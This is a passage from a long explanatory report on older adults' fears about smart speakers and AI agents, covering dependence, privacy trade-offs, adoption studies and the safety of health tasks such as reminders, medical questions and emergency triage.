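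A daughter may fear that a smart speaker will lead her mother to stop seeing people, while her mother fears that the same device will lead her daughter to stop visiting. Someone who interviews only the daughter will hear about the mother's habits but not about the daughter's visits.

The professional carers' worry about readings is also about someone other than the patient relying on the device. One said it might be harder to take patients' needs seriously when clear facts contradicted them. In that case the nurse trusts the device too much, and the patient suffers as a result. The same could happen with a speaker if a clinic used it for daily check-ins and then gave the logged answers more weight than what the patient said in person.

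Professional carers also doubted that reminders would work for people with dementia. One said that some patients need a person standing next to them saying "take your pill now", and that others don't understand what the pill is and throw it away. A family that stops supervising because the speaker gives the reminders would be relying on it too much, even if it never missed one.

### A speaker she was afraid to unplug

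People can also become dependent without fearing it. The 62-year-old woman in the card-sorting study, who trusted Alexa more than she trusted many people, had decorated her Echo Show with white stones and a flower. Cuadra and colleagues report that she said good morning and good night to it nearly every day. She found it less judgmental than her family, and she didn't like visitors asking it things she thought might offend it.

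She was afraid to unplug the voice assistant. She remembered the researcher telling her that it would come straight back on when she plugged it in again, but she still feared that it wouldn't work. She also trusted it to watch her while she slept and expected it to tell her if she sleepwalked.

Her fear of unplugging the speaker and her trust in it at night are different problems. The fear shows that she had come to need the speaker's company, and correct information about the plug did not change that. Her trust looks more like overreliance, since nothing in the researchers' account of how they set up the device suggests that it could detect sleepwalking. She could have tested that belief, or someone could have corrected it. Her attachment also led her to give up some privacy by accepting a camera on her while she slept, which most people would not want. Advice to unplug the speaker at night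 would not help her much.

It is less clear that the attachment harmed her. The speaker often brightened her day, and she still had visitors, who talked to it too. She was also one person, younger than 65, living alone during a pandemic. Looking for attachment only among the heaviest users would miss cases like hers. In the first five weeks, her median was 41 recorded activities a week, while the other four participants' medians ranged from 36 to 71.

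### Do the losses happen?

*Conversational Agents for Older Adults' Health* includes 36 studies that measured some effect on older people's health. Twenty-six found a positive effect, eight found none, and two found a negative one.

Most of these studies tested, while people still had the device, whether it provided the benefits its designers intended. But someone who fears losing an ability wants to know what she will be able to do by herself after two years with the speaker. The review describes no study that tested this by taking the device away.

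The results on physical activity are the most encouraging. Four studies found that people walked more. In one, a randomised trial by Bickmore and colleagues (2013), people with an automated exercise coach took significantly more steps at first, but the difference was no longer significant by 12 months. *The Impact of Digital Coaching Intervention for Improving Healthy Ageing Dimensions* tested the coach that came out of the same project as Santini's focus groups, with people aged 55 and over who were moving from work to retirement. A human coach also helped for the first five weeks, during which physical activity, mental well-being and self-efficacy (confidence in their ability to manage) all improved. After the human coach stopped, only the gain in activity lasted. Participants wanted to keep meeting the human coach occasionally.

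That is good news about exercise coaches, but it has little bearing on Kowalski's participants, who could stay in their chairs because the speaker turned on the lamps. A single device could both prompt walks and control the lamps, but we can't assume that the walks would make up for the lost movement around the house.

Dependence on the device for company is hard to study because researchers can measure two different things. *Smart Speaker–Based Applications to Support Social Connectedness in Older Adult Residents* distinguishes social isolation, a lack of contact and relationships, from loneliness, the feeling that one's relationships fall short. Nearly a quarter of Americans aged 65 and over are isolated, while estimates of loneliness range from 17% to 57%. A device could easily improve one and worsen the other. For example, a widow who chats to her speaker all afternoon may feel less lonely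 but see fewer people than she did a year ago.

Park and Kim (2022), one of the few teams to follow people for more than two months, found that loneliness fell among older people living alone who used smart speakers. That is a benefit, but it doesn't show whether their contact with other people also fell. Three other studies found that assistants of some kind helped people maintain social connections, but Soubutts and colleagues (2022) found more tension in some families because an older relative's conversations with an Amazon Echo disturbed everyone else. Research on technology in general doesn't answer this question either, since *The association between information and communication technologies, loneliness and social connectedness* describes the findings on internet use, loneliness and isolation as inconsistent.

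There is the least evidence about effects on memory and judgement. Two studies in the review found that an assistant supported older people's cognitive ability, and the review reports none that found a decline. But only five of the studies that measured effects ran for more than two months, and 65 of the 78 user studies had fewer than 50 older participants. If relying on a speaker did weaken someone's memory, the decline would probably take years, and researchers would need a similar group without speakers to separate the effect from ordinary ageing.

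The review's search also ended in June 2024, before Alexa+ came out. Earlier assistants could remember a fact or an appointment for someone. An assistant that drafts emails and plans the week takes over much more of a person's thinking, so the fear Chung's participants expressed is more plausible now than it was then.

The fear of looking unable to cope is different because the feeling is itself the harm, so researchers can measure it without waiting years. Stara and colleagues (2021) found this fear among people with dementia. Some thought a conversational agent could make them more confident about living their lives, but its presence also constantly reminded them that they were getting older.

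### Less dependent on people, more dependent on the device

Kowalski and colleagues list independence among the benefits of voice assistants, because an assistant can do things that a disabled person might otherwise need help with. Schlomann, Wahl and colleagues (2021), in *Potential and Pitfalls of Digital Voice Assistants in Older Adults*, accept this but argue that people who depend less on personal help may depend more on the assistant. Their paper is an opinion piece that draws partly on Kowalski's study and on one by Trajkova and Martin-Hammond in which older people feared losing competence and autonomy.

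Both can easily be true of one person. A woman with stiff hands might have a neighbour who comes in every evening to turn on the lamp and set her alarm. With a speaker she can do both herself, so she relies on the speaker instead of her neighbour. She loses no ability, because she couldn't manage the switch anyway, but she may lose the evening visit. If she also lets the speaker keep her shopping list, which she used to plan in her head, she gives up some daily practice at remembering without becoming less dependent on anyone, because no one helped her with the list before.

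It therefore helps to ask, for each task, who did it before. If someone else did it, the older person could lose contact with them. If she did it herself, she could lose the ability to do it. If nobody did it, as with calling for help after a fall in an empty flat, she may have little to lose, provided that the speaker can really do it. Chung's participants were therefore consistent in fearing that fast answers would make them lazy thinkers while saying that their most important reason for getting a speaker was help in an emergency.

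### Questions that bring out each fear

"Are you worried about becoming dependent?" is as vague as "Do you worry about privacy?", and a proud person will say no. Questions about an ordinary day should work better. The questions below draw on what participants in these studies said, but they are suggestions and have not been tested as a questionnaire.

| What the person may fear | What to ask | What to listen for |
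|---|---|---|
| The device taking over decisions | "Should it ever speak up before you've asked it something?" | Annoyance at being told what to do, which is different from a fear of forgetting |
| Losing mental sharpness | "When you can't think of a name or a date, what do you do now?" | Pride or pleasure in working it out |
| Moving less | "What do you get up for during the day that this could do from your chair?" | Trips across the room that are most of the day's walking |
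| Losing company | "Who would you speak to less if this did the reminding?" | Calls and visits that depend on a practical excuse |
| Looking unable to cope | "If a friend asked what it was for, what would you say?" | An answer that mentions music and leaves out the tablets |

Asking someone who already has a speaker "What would you miss if it stopped working for a week?" covers both kinds of reliance. "The radio" is an ordinary answer. "I wouldn't know when to take my tablets" suggests that a skill has lapsed, and "I'd be frightened at night" is a reason to ask what the person thinks the speaker does at night.

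Carers should get their own version of the question, in a separate conversation: "What would you stop doing if this worked perfectly?" A son may say he could stop visiting on Wednesdays, without having considered that his mother might prefer his visits to the voice assistant.

The answers will also go out of date. When Santini and colleagues phoned 27 of their participants during the pandemic, people who had been suspicious of the coach were more open to it, and many now wanted it to encourage exercise and contact with others. Those 27 had agreed to talk about the coach again, so they may have been keener on it than the other participants. Still, a lockdown, a fall or the death of a husband who used to remember things for the couple can change what a person is willing to depend on.

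## Weighing the worries against the benefits

Some people worry about a voice assistant but still use it every day, while others have no worries but don't use theirs. Whether people use one depends partly on what they get from it and on whether something they already own does the job just as well.

### What older people gain

Most of the studies in *Conversational Agents for Older Adults' Health* that measured effects on health reported a benefit. The most common was better emotional well-being, which eight studies reported. Four reported more walking, and two reported healthier eating.

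Few of these studies lasted more than two months, though, and the review also mixes very different devices. Of its 72 papers, 39 (54%, though the review says "nearly half") concern robots or animated characters on a screen. Another 21 concern voice assistants, and only 13 of those used speakers that anyone can buy. Robots and animated characters provided most of the companionship, coaching and therapy, while voice assistants were used more for looking up health information. So when the review reports that an assistant cheered someone up or got them walking, the assistant may well not have been a speaker.

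Older people were also less keen on these devices than the health results might suggest. Of the 15 studies that reported older people's willingness to accept a device, 11 found low acceptance. Both sets of results can be true, because trials measure how a device affects people who have agreed to use it, and those people may still not want it afterwards. In some studies, people preferred a human helper or the laptop they already knew. Failed conversations also put people off. Desai and Chin found that these breakdowns affected older people's acceptance more than younger people's, and Harrington and colleagues found that assistants often failed to understand the dialects and accents of older Black users.

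Some people also had practical objections, such as the cost of the device, the electricity and the internet connection. Participants in a study by Nallam and colleagues asked whether the medical information was up to date and what would happen when the internet went down.

Dino and colleagues reviewed 20 studies and avoided the problem of mixed devices by excluding robots and chatbots. They report that a memory-training programme delivered through a speaker improved memory and attention scores. They also report less loneliness and depression among speaker users, particularly those living alone. However, Wi-Fi faults and trouble phrasing commands limited what the speakers could do, and shallow conversation frustrated people who were enthusiastic at first.

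The studies were mostly small, and the most common size was 11 to 20 participants. Eight of the 20 got full marks on a standard quality checklist, but good methods don't make up for a small sample. Fifteen recruited healthy older adults, who probably have the least to gain from a device that saves them from reading, typing or getting up. Averages from these studies may therefore underestimate how much a voice assistant would help someone who is losing her sight, and overestimate how much it would help someone who manages well with a phone.

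### After a year with an Echo

In *Alexa is a Toy* (2020), Trajkova and Martin-Hammond give the clearest picture of how healthy, comfortable older people use a smart speaker once the novelty has worn off. They ran eight focus groups with 38 people aged 65 and over who lived independently in a retirement community with three sites in and around Washington, D.C. The community had given Echo speakers and technical help to residents who volunteered for an early adopters' programme. Thirty-six participants had owned an Echo for at least a year, and the other two were still deciding.

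The residents seemed especially likely to take to smart speakers, since they had asked to take part, most were well off, and 18 had at least a master's degree. Yet only seven used the Echo every day. Twenty-four used it a little, and five had stopped using it, some of whom gave it away. The most common uses were music (16 people), alarms, reminders and the time (10), and the weather (9).

The main reason for this was that the Echo did nothing they needed. One resident preferred to check the weather on an iPhone, which also showed the days ahead. Another had kept an iPad in their lap for about seven years and found voice assistants slower. Amazon sent emails suggesting new things to try, but one man thought 99% of them were silly. Several people who played music on the Echo still described themselves as non-users, because they could easily have played it some other way. The word "toy" in the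 title refers to this view of the Echo.

Residents also believed in their own abilities and liked using them. One thought Alexa could be "an unfortunate thing" for people who were independent and wanted to stay that way, and others associated it with laziness. Trajkova and Martin-Hammond point out a contradiction, since the same people often used a computer for the same tasks. It may not be much of a contradiction, because someone who looks up the forecast on a phone feels that she found it herself, whereas asking for it aloud can feel like being waited on.

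Many residents thought the Echo would suit somebody else, or themselves in a few years. One had joined the programme to learn how to use the speaker before needing it. That is sensible, because new commands are likely to be harder to learn after a stroke.

Privacy was another reason for using the Echo less, and often it was a spouse who was worried. One woman kept the microphone off when her husband was home and turned it on for news and music when he went out. One man's wife made him move the device from the bedroom to his study, where he occasionally played with it. Other spouses objected to its sound. One man's wife had an anxiety disorder, and hearing the Echo come on frightened her. She was always home when he was, so he never had a good time to use it. A resident with hearing aids kept turning the volume up, but his wife, who had excellent hearing, wanted it down.

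According to the paper, compromises like these often ended with the couple abandoning the speaker. The paper doesn't report how many people cut back for each reason, so we can't tell from it whether privacy mattered more than boredom. The focus groups may also have made opinions look more alike than they were. After a neighbour has called Alexa a toy, for example, a resident might hesitate to admit saying good night to it.

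The complaints about usefulness are probably the most dated part of the study. One resident wanted features that worked every time instead of one time in six. Assistants built on large language models should handle loosely worded requests better, but that wouldn't reassure the husband who didn't want a microphone in the flat.

### Does greater need change the trade?

Lachs and Mitzner studied people with more to gain. Their 14 participants were aged 61 to 91, with an average age of 71, and had lived with a mobility disability for at least ten years. Ten had multiple sclerosis. The researchers gave each participant an Echo Show, a smart plug and a smart light, none of which they had used before, along with printed guides written for older users. After ten weeks, they interviewed the participants about privacy.

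Ten of the 14 participants said they had no specific privacy concerns about the Echo. The other four had concerns, for example that it was listening to their conversations or watching the room. Participants used it for many things, including asking medical questions, setting reminders and controlling the light. One said that convenience outweighed privacy, and explained: "I've had to give up privacy from the beginning of having a disability."

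| | Retirement community residents | People with mobility disabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 38 | 14 |
| Time with the device | At least a year, for 36 of them | Ten weeks |
| Equipment | Echo without a screen | Echo with a screen, smart plug and smart light |
| How they came to take part | Volunteered for an early adopters' programme | Agreed to an optional follow-up to a larger study |
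| Main result | 7 used it daily, 24 a little, 5 had stopped | 10 had no specific privacy concerns, 4 did |

The table doesn't prove that need makes people accept the loss of privacy. The second group had the speaker for only ten weeks, and the first group may also have been enthusiastic at that point. The second group also had more equipment, including smart lights, which are much more useful to someone who struggles to reach the switch. Lachs and Mitzner also acknowledge that the people in the follow-up had chosen to use the device long-term, so anyone who had found that the benefits didn't outweigh the worries was probably missing.

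The interview questions may have influenced the answers too. Participants heard that privacy and convenience can be seen as opposites, so that more of one may mean less of the other, and then had to say which mattered more to them. Some might otherwise have said they wanted both. The paper also does not report how many chose convenience.

The retirement community allows a fairer comparison because every resident was offered the same device and help. Fifteen of the 38 residents reported a disability, but only seven residents used the Echo daily, so at least eight of the 15 did not. Disability in general was not enough to make the speaker worthwhile.

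The benefit seems to depend on whether the speaker makes up for a specific ability the person has lost. One daily user could no longer see the clock or read the community's newsletter, so he asked Alexa for the time and the day's events. The resident with hearing aids also had a disability, but the speaker made it more of a nuisance. A family has identified a need for a speaker if they know their father can't read the clock, but not if they know only that he is getting frail.

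Needing help can also make the loss of privacy seem smaller. Someone who has help with washing and dressing already lets other people into the most private parts of her day, so a microphone in the kitchen may seem like a small further intrusion. But unlike a carer, who leaves at the end of a visit, a recording may stay in an account for years.

The participant who chose convenience also said, "I don't want to have to struggle so hard." That is a good reason to accept the device, but it doesn't mean the participant was happy with the terms. Because people who badly need something will accept worse terms to get it, designers have a reason to improve the terms they offer.

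### The privacy calculus

Researchers call this trade-off the "privacy calculus". The idea is that people disclose information when they expect the benefit to outweigh the risk, which depends on how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. For example, a woman might tell a voice assistant about her medication because she thinks the reminders are useful and a leak is unlikely.

In this simple form, the idea leaves out the alternatives, which the retirement community residents talked about constantly. As an invented example, suppose a reminder is worth 10 points to a woman, and her unease about having a microphone in the room subtracts 2. If she has no other way to get reminders, she should want the speaker. But if the phone she already carries gives her 9 of those 10 points, the speaker adds only 1, which is less than the 2 she loses to unease, so she leaves it in the box. For a woman who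 can't see the phone's screen, the phone may be worth only 3 points, so the speaker adds 7, which outweighs the same unease.

Both women dislike the microphone equally but make opposite decisions. This fits the two groups better than the idea that people with disabilities care less about privacy, since all 14 of Lachs and Mitzner's participants said that control over their personal information was important.

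Trajkova and Martin-Hammond cite earlier work by Melenhorst and colleagues, which found that benefit mattered to older people both when they adopted a technology and when they rejected it. *Conversational Agents for Older Adults' Health* reports Czaja's finding that older people would often give up some privacy and control for something useful, especially if it helped them keep living independently.

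None of this is a proper test. Researchers could run one by asking older people in a survey to rate the benefit and risk of telling the assistant one particular thing, then checking who went on to tell it. Spangler's surveys measured trust and comfort, not benefit and risk. Lachs and Mitzner came closer, but they interviewed people who had already lived with the device for ten weeks and may have been justifying what they already did.

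There are also several reasons to doubt that a decision to use a speaker shows that its benefits outweigh its risks.

People can only weigh the risks they know about. Ten of the 14 participants said they had read the terms of use, which is surprisingly high if accurate, and Lachs and Mitzner describe most of the group as at least somewhat informed. Yet most did not know that they could mute the Echo, and eight had never looked at its privacy settings. All 14 felt that they controlled what they shared. One said this was "because I decide what I will use it for", but a speaker can also start recording when it mistakes a word on television for its wake word.

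Resignation has a similar effect. Someone who thinks that companies already know everything about her will see little extra risk in a speaker, so even a trivial benefit can be enough to persuade her to use one. Under the privacy calculus, she would seem content with the bargain, when she has really given up on getting a better one. Cuadra's team found this attitude in most of the five people they interviewed.

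The person living with the speaker often didn't choose it. Most of Bonilla and Martin-Hammond's participants got theirs from relatives. One of the busy retirement community residents joked that "our kids think we just sit around, so we get these toys." A daughter who buys the speaker may gain most of the reassurance while her mother bears most of the loss of privacy. The same mismatch arises between spouses. The husband who objected to the Echo had to live with its microphone and got nothing he wanted in return, so for him the drawbacks clearly outweighed the benefits, whether or not they did for his wife.

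Visitors have even less say. One of Lachs and Mitzner's participants worried that the Echo might hear her and her husband discussing friends who wanted their serious illnesses kept private. A decision based only on the owner's information would leave out those friends' privacy.

Older people also weigh personal agency, meaning their ability to act and decide for themselves. *Navigating Privacy and Trust* (Larubbio, Grba and Freed, 2025) describes them as balancing it with usability and data privacy. The resident who thought Alexa was unfortunate for independent people was not complaining about data, so a promise from Amazon to delete every recording within a second would not have given them any more reason to use it.

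The privacy calculus is therefore more useful as a set of questions than as an account of what people do. A family can use it to ask what the speaker adds to what is already in the house, what it exposes, and who is affected by each drawback. Having an Echo on the kitchen counter doesn't show that someone has answered all of those questions.

### How an explanation can change the answer

If people are weighing risks they don't understand, explaining the device should help. Jin and colleagues tried this while studying an assistant for reminiscence therapy, in which people talk about their memories to improve their well-being. *Conversational Agents for Older Adults' Health* reports that explaining what the assistant did removed participants' privacy concerns, and they became more willing to share data with it. The review also reports that people in Santini's work were more receptive once they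 knew what an assistant was for and how it might benefit them.

Companies would find this very encouraging, which is a reason for some caution. The review's summary doesn't include what the researchers told people about data storage or human reviewers. Explaining the functions mostly teaches people about the benefits. It can also reassure them simply because a pleasant researcher takes their questions seriously.

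Information can also have the opposite effect. In Cuadra's card-sorting exercise, participants who had said "I don't care" began to object once they learned who would receive their data, whereas Jin's participants had learned about the functions. This suggests that whoever writes the explanation has a lot of influence over the answer.

Whether people can say afterwards who receives their information and how to stop the sharing is therefore a better test of an explanation than whether they become more willing to share. A good explanation should leave some people more willing and others less. If everyone agrees to share after hearing it, it has probably left something out.

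Explaining privacy controls can also give people an option besides accepting the speaker as it is or going without it. When Lachs and Mitzner told their participants about the mute function, eight said they would use it. Most also liked the idea of deleting their command history, though one added the condition "as long as it doesn't impact use". If someone had explained these controls from the first day, these people could have kept most of the benefit while giving up less privacy.

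### Older people and Meta's Muse

The choice is becoming harder as assistants do more. In September 2026 Meta, the owner of Facebook, released Muse, an AI agent that carries out tasks as well as answering questions. It can order groceries, send emails, book appointments and phone customer service. People can type to it, and Meta has announced an avatar for spoken conversation and a keychain-sized device for using Muse without a phone, according to ABC News' *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026).

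Chow (2026) reports in *Meta's Muse AI Is Winning Over Older Adults. Privacy Experts Are Worried* that older Americans are embracing Muse for everyday tasks and companionship. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* that more than 10 million people had used it by late October, though that figure covers all ages.

The News International's *Why more retirees are turning to AI chatbots than ever* (2026) cites AARP research in which the share of Americans aged 50 and over using generative AI rose from 9% in 2023 to 30% in 2025. The article says that retirees use chatbots for tasks that once meant phoning a relative or spending an afternoon at a government office. Few people will miss the office visits, but the calls to relatives may have provided social contact as well as practical help.

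Muse does much more than play music and report the weather, so the "toy" complaint applies less to it, but it also needs far more access to personal information. ABC News quotes two security specialists who advise against it. Tate Jarrow, a consultant, would not trust Meta with that much access. Patrick Wardle, who works on the security of Apple devices, warns that it could let attackers take over a person's "digital life" without the person noticing. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, says the company designed Muse for privacy and keeps passwords and card numbers in a store that Muse can't read. He has also promised an optional higher level of security that would prevent even Meta from seeing what Muse holds.

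With a smart speaker, people can avoid much of the risk and keep much of the benefit, for example by using it for the radio and never mentioning their health. That is harder with an agent, which can't sort out a parking ticket or cancel a forgotten subscription without seeing the relevant accounts. Meta also has a commercial interest in some of the tasks, since Osmonbekov reports that it plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale. An older man who asks Muse to find him a blood pressure monitor would want to know about this fee before he accepts its suggestion.

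Muse's popularity doesn't show whether its older users gain more from it than they give up. They may not know what it can see, or may no longer care. Their enthusiasm may also fade, since they had had Muse for less than two months when Chow wrote about them. The residents in Trajkova and Martin-Hammond's study were also keen at first.

### A worked choice: speaker, phone alarm or pendant

Margaret, an invented example, is 79 and lives with her husband, who doesn't want a microphone in the flat. Her hands are a little stiff, but she sees well and uses a mobile phone every day. She forgets her evening tablet about once a week, and in March she fell in the bathroom. Her daughter has offered to buy her a smart speaker and set it up on the daughter's account.

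The alarm on the phone Margaret already owns could do part of the same job. So could a pendant alarm, a button worn round the neck that calls a monitoring centre or a relative.

| | Smart speaker | Phone alarm | Pendant alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The evening tablet | Announces the reminder in one room | Rings wherever the phone is | Usually no help |
| A fall in the bathroom | Helps only if it can hear her, is online and can call someone | No help, though she could phone if she had it with her | Calls for help at one press, if she is wearing it |
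| New information about her | Recordings, transcripts and times, all visible to her daughter | Almost none | Her contact details and a record of alarm calls |
| Effect on her husband | A microphone he objects to | Some ringing | Very little |
| What might put her off | Asking aloud for things she can do herself | Fiddling with the settings | Looking like someone who can't cope |

The phone alarm is the best way to remind her to take the tablet. It costs nothing, involves no new company and doesn't bother her husband. The speaker would save her a few taps, which would help her stiff fingers, but she only has to set a repeating alarm once.

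Falls are a more serious problem. Residents in Trajkova and Martin-Hammond's study made a good case for calling for help by voice. Their bathrooms had an emergency cord about four feet up the wall, and one resident asked how anyone was supposed to reach it from the floor. A pendant also solves that problem, because the person who falls is wearing it. A speaker would have to pick up her voice through the bathroom door or be inside the bathroom, where even people who are relaxed about microphones might not want one.

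So Margaret should set the phone alarm and get a pendant. The main reason left to buy the speaker is music, which is a good reason but not enough to overrule her husband.

Changing one detail can reverse the answer. If Margaret's sight fails, the phone becomes much less useful to her, and a speaker that tells her the time and reads her the news becomes a practical aid. Her husband's objection still matters, but they could keep the speaker in one room and mute it when he is there, as one couple in the study did, provided nobody is relying on it to detect a fall.

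If an older woman finds an alarm pendant embarrassing and leaves it in a drawer, it can't help her, and a speaker that can hear her and call her daughter would be better. Her family should ask whether she would wear a pendant before they pay for one, and believe her if she says no.

If her husband died, the case for the speaker would be stronger, because the objection to the microphone would no longer apply and she would have lost the person most likely to hear her fall. The speaker might also be some company in the evenings, but her daughter would have to be careful not to treat it as a reason to ring less often.

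The daughter's reason for offering a speaker also matters. If she mostly wants to know that her mother is up and about in the morning, the speaker mainly benefits her. There is nothing wrong with that, and Margaret might gladly give up some privacy to stop her daughter worrying. But Margaret can only choose to do this for her daughter if her daughter is open about the reason.

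## Deciding which health tasks the assistant can safely do

A household that gets a smart speaker still has to decide which tasks to trust it with. The same device can play dance music and phone for help after a fall, but a failed call for help is far more serious because someone could die.

It also matters whether the person would notice the failure. If the radio doesn't come on, she knows immediately and can do something else. If her blood pressure reading never reaches the nurse, she may go on believing the nurse has seen it. The order of the tasks below is based on both considerations and is a judgement, not a study finding.

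| Task | What can go wrong | How the person would notice | Check or human contact needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music | Wrong song, no connection | At once | None |
| Exercise prompts | A movement that is unsafe for her | Pain, dizziness or a fall | A nurse, doctor or physiotherapist agrees the exercises first |
| Appointment reminders | Wrong day or time, nobody in the room | Often only after missing the appointment | The appointment letter or a wall calendar |
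| Medicine reminders | Wrong time, misheard name, no reminder, a dose taken twice | Perhaps not at all | A pill box with a compartment for each dose, and a pharmacist's advice on missed doses |
| Health questions | A wrong or incomplete answer, or a good answer to a misheard question | Rarely, since wrong answers sound like right ones | A pharmacist, nurse or doctor, before she acts on the answer |
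| Symptom reports | A misheard number, a skipped question, a report that nobody reads | Silence, which could also mean that all is well | A named person who confirms receiving the report |
| Emergency calls | The speaker doesn't hear her, has no connection or reaches nobody | When she needs help | Test calls and a second way to get help |

### Prompts and reminders

Exercise prompts are riskier than they look. A reminder to take the usual walk is fine for most people, but a large language model can also invent balance exercises for a woman who fell last month.

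The best evidence on spoken coaching comes from *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (Viranda, Wang and colleagues, 2026), in which 80 older adults talked at home for three days to ARC, an assistant built on a version of GPT-4o. ARC followed session plans covering memory, mood, social life and physical activity. It waited for three seconds of silence before replying, because older people often pause for longer. Participants completed 473 sessions of about six minutes each. They generally liked ARC and said they would use it.

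ARC's main fault was leaving out steps that the plans required. Straying from the plans was less of a problem. A missing step matters little in a chat about the past, but in an exercise session it might be the instruction to hold on to a chair. The researchers did not measure whether ARC improved anyone's health.

Voice assistants can mishear the names of medicines when people set reminders. *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants* (Bickmore, Ólafsson and O'Leary, 2021) gives examples based on real Siri errors. Lisinopril, a blood pressure medicine, became "opal Anderson", and Coumadin, a brand of the blood thinner warfarin, became "Cumberland". A reminder to "take the evening tablets" avoids this problem because the assistant doesn't have to recognise a medicine's name, and it also reveals less to visitors who hear it.

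A repeated reminder can also cause a double dose if, for example, someone forgets that she took her tablet at eight and takes another when the speaker reminds her again at quarter past. The speaker can't detect whether she has taken a tablet, but an empty compartment in a pill box would show her that she has. How harmful this is depends on the medicine. A pharmacist can advise which tablets she must never miss or double, and those need a backup that doesn't depend on the speaker.

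### Asking Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant in 2018

The best-known safety test of voice assistants, *Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants for Medical Information* (Bickmore, Trinh and colleagues, 2018), is now mostly of historical interest. In a university laboratory, 54 people put medical problems to Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant in their own words. They were aged 21 to 75, with an average age of 42, so this was not a study of older people. Each person got two medicine problems and one emergency per assistant, with up to five minutes for each. They then told the researchers what they would do.

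Participants reached a decision in 168 of 394 tasks (43%). A doctor and a pharmacist judged that 49 of those decisions (29%) could have caused harm, including 27 (16%) that could have caused death. These figures don't measure how often ordinary use harms people, because the two raters considered the worst that could happen and the researchers wrote the problems to be difficult.

| Assistant | Tasks | Decisions reached | Could cause harm | Could cause death |
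|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexa | 136 | 11 | 2 | 2 |
| Siri | 129 | 100 | 27 | 18 |
| Google Assistant | 129 | 57 | 20 | 7 |

Alexa looks the safest mainly because it almost never gave people anything to act on. When people did reach a decision, it was potentially harmful 27% of the time with Siri and 35% of the time with Google Assistant. An assistant that answers every question has to be right much more often to be as safe as one that usually says it doesn't know.

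One participant had to imagine taking OxyContin, an opioid painkiller, and asked Siri how many drinks were safe on a night out. Siri set an alarm for ten o'clock. The participant took this to mean that drinking was fine until ten, a conclusion that judges rated as potentially fatal.

Another participant told Siri about a man who had clutched his chest and collapsed. Siri garbled this, so the participant left out the chest pain, which was the most important fact, and asked only what to do "if a guy falls down". The participant got advice suited to a fall.

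The researchers analysed 44 of the harmful cases and blamed the user alone for 20, the assistant alone for 13 and both for 11. In the most common pattern, the user left out a fact and acted on a correct answer to the incomplete question. The split of blame seems a little hard on the users, because a pharmacist would have asked for the missing fact.

### What newer systems do better

Large language models can handle a long question that mentions a headache, asthma, a nut allergy and a blood thinner, and they can draw on far more medical information than the assistants of 2018. It is less clear whether people make better decisions with them.

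In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 British adults written medical scenarios. Some typed questions to one of three language models, while a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge. When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and worse at naming a condition.

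The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the person's first message left out information the model needed, much as in 2018. Even when a model mentioned a relevant condition, people often didn't include it in their final answer. Two people described almost the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain, but one was rightly told to get emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

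The three models in Bean's study, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, are now old, and newer ones may be better at getting missing facts from users. But medical knowledge was already the strongest part of the performance, so more medical knowledge won't necessarily fix the problems in conversations with users.

Tests of emergency triage, which means deciding how urgently someone needs care, also have mixed results. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, found that OpenAI's health service gave advice that was not urgent enough in 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52%). This result, which got a lot of attention, comes from four written cases about two conditions, a worsening asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes. The imaginary patients were 36 and 23 years old. For stroke, meningitis, a severe allergic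 reaction and a tear in the main artery, none of the 128 responses gave advice that was not urgent enough.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested six other models on the same four cases. The models failed 17% of the time when they had to pick a letter in the original format, and 50% of the time when they replied freely to a message written as a patient might write it. Every free reply scored as a failure told the patient to see someone the same day, but the scoring required sending them to the emergency department.

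In many of the free replies, the advice to go to hospital also depended on something the patient should check first. Someone who is short of breath would find it hard to remember three spoken conditions and check whether she meets each one, though the same advice may be sensible on a screen.

Two recent tests are closer to the health problems of later life:

- *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (2026) covers breathing problems. GPT-5.5 did best of three models and answered many questions well, but all three sometimes underestimated the urgency. The paper says such models should not decide on their own about emergencies, medicine changes or oxygen settings.
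- *Large language models for late-life depression* (2026) found advice that was not urgent enough in 10% of ChatGPT's responses, 16% of Gemini's and 22% of those from Doubao, a Chinese chatbot.

Some advice is dangerous only because of the age of the person asking. In *GrandGuard*, Fan, Yang and colleagues (2026) use the example of repairing a ceiling light alone in the dark, which is much riskier for someone unsteady on their feet. They tested ten models on 500 such requests. To pass, a reply had to point out the age-related danger and avoid helping with the request. Depending on the model, 10% to 77% of replies failed, and 3% to 28% failed on both counts. Researchers and a language model wrote the requests, so the test doesn't show how often older people ask such things.

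The systems have improved at understanding questions, at medical knowledge and at recognising textbook emergencies. But none of these tests had older people ask Alexa+ or Gemini for Home a medical question aloud and then recorded what they did next. In ARC's study, older people did speak aloud, but it tested coaching rather than answers to medical questions.

### Why people believe a spoken answer

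A speaker without a screen gives one answer in a steady voice, and the listener can't look back over it. The listener often can't tell where the answer came from or whether the speaker recognized the question correctly. With a page of search results, a reader can see several sources, reread a sentence, or notice that a website is selling something.

People respond to a confident tone. One of Bean's participants explained a decision by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident". Bickmore's 2021 paper cites a study in which many older smart speaker users trusted any information they got from the device. *Conversational Agents for Older Adults' Health* adds that people who don't know how these systems work are more likely to trust them, so they may be less likely to look for mistakes that they would already find harder to spot.

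Google (2026) tells buyers of its Gemini speaker to "check responses for accuracy". This is reasonable advice, but people who bought a speaker because they can no longer read a screen will have trouble following it.

### Do warnings, sources and questions help?

In a 2021 experiment, Bickmore and colleagues tested two remedies for voice assistants, repeating the user's question and adding a warning. Thirty-two people, aged 42 on average, each read four medicine questions aloud to a simulated assistant, which always gave potentially harmful advice. Before answering, the assistant repeated the question, sometimes correctly and sometimes with errors. Half the answers ended with a warning that the information was no alternative to a doctor's advice.

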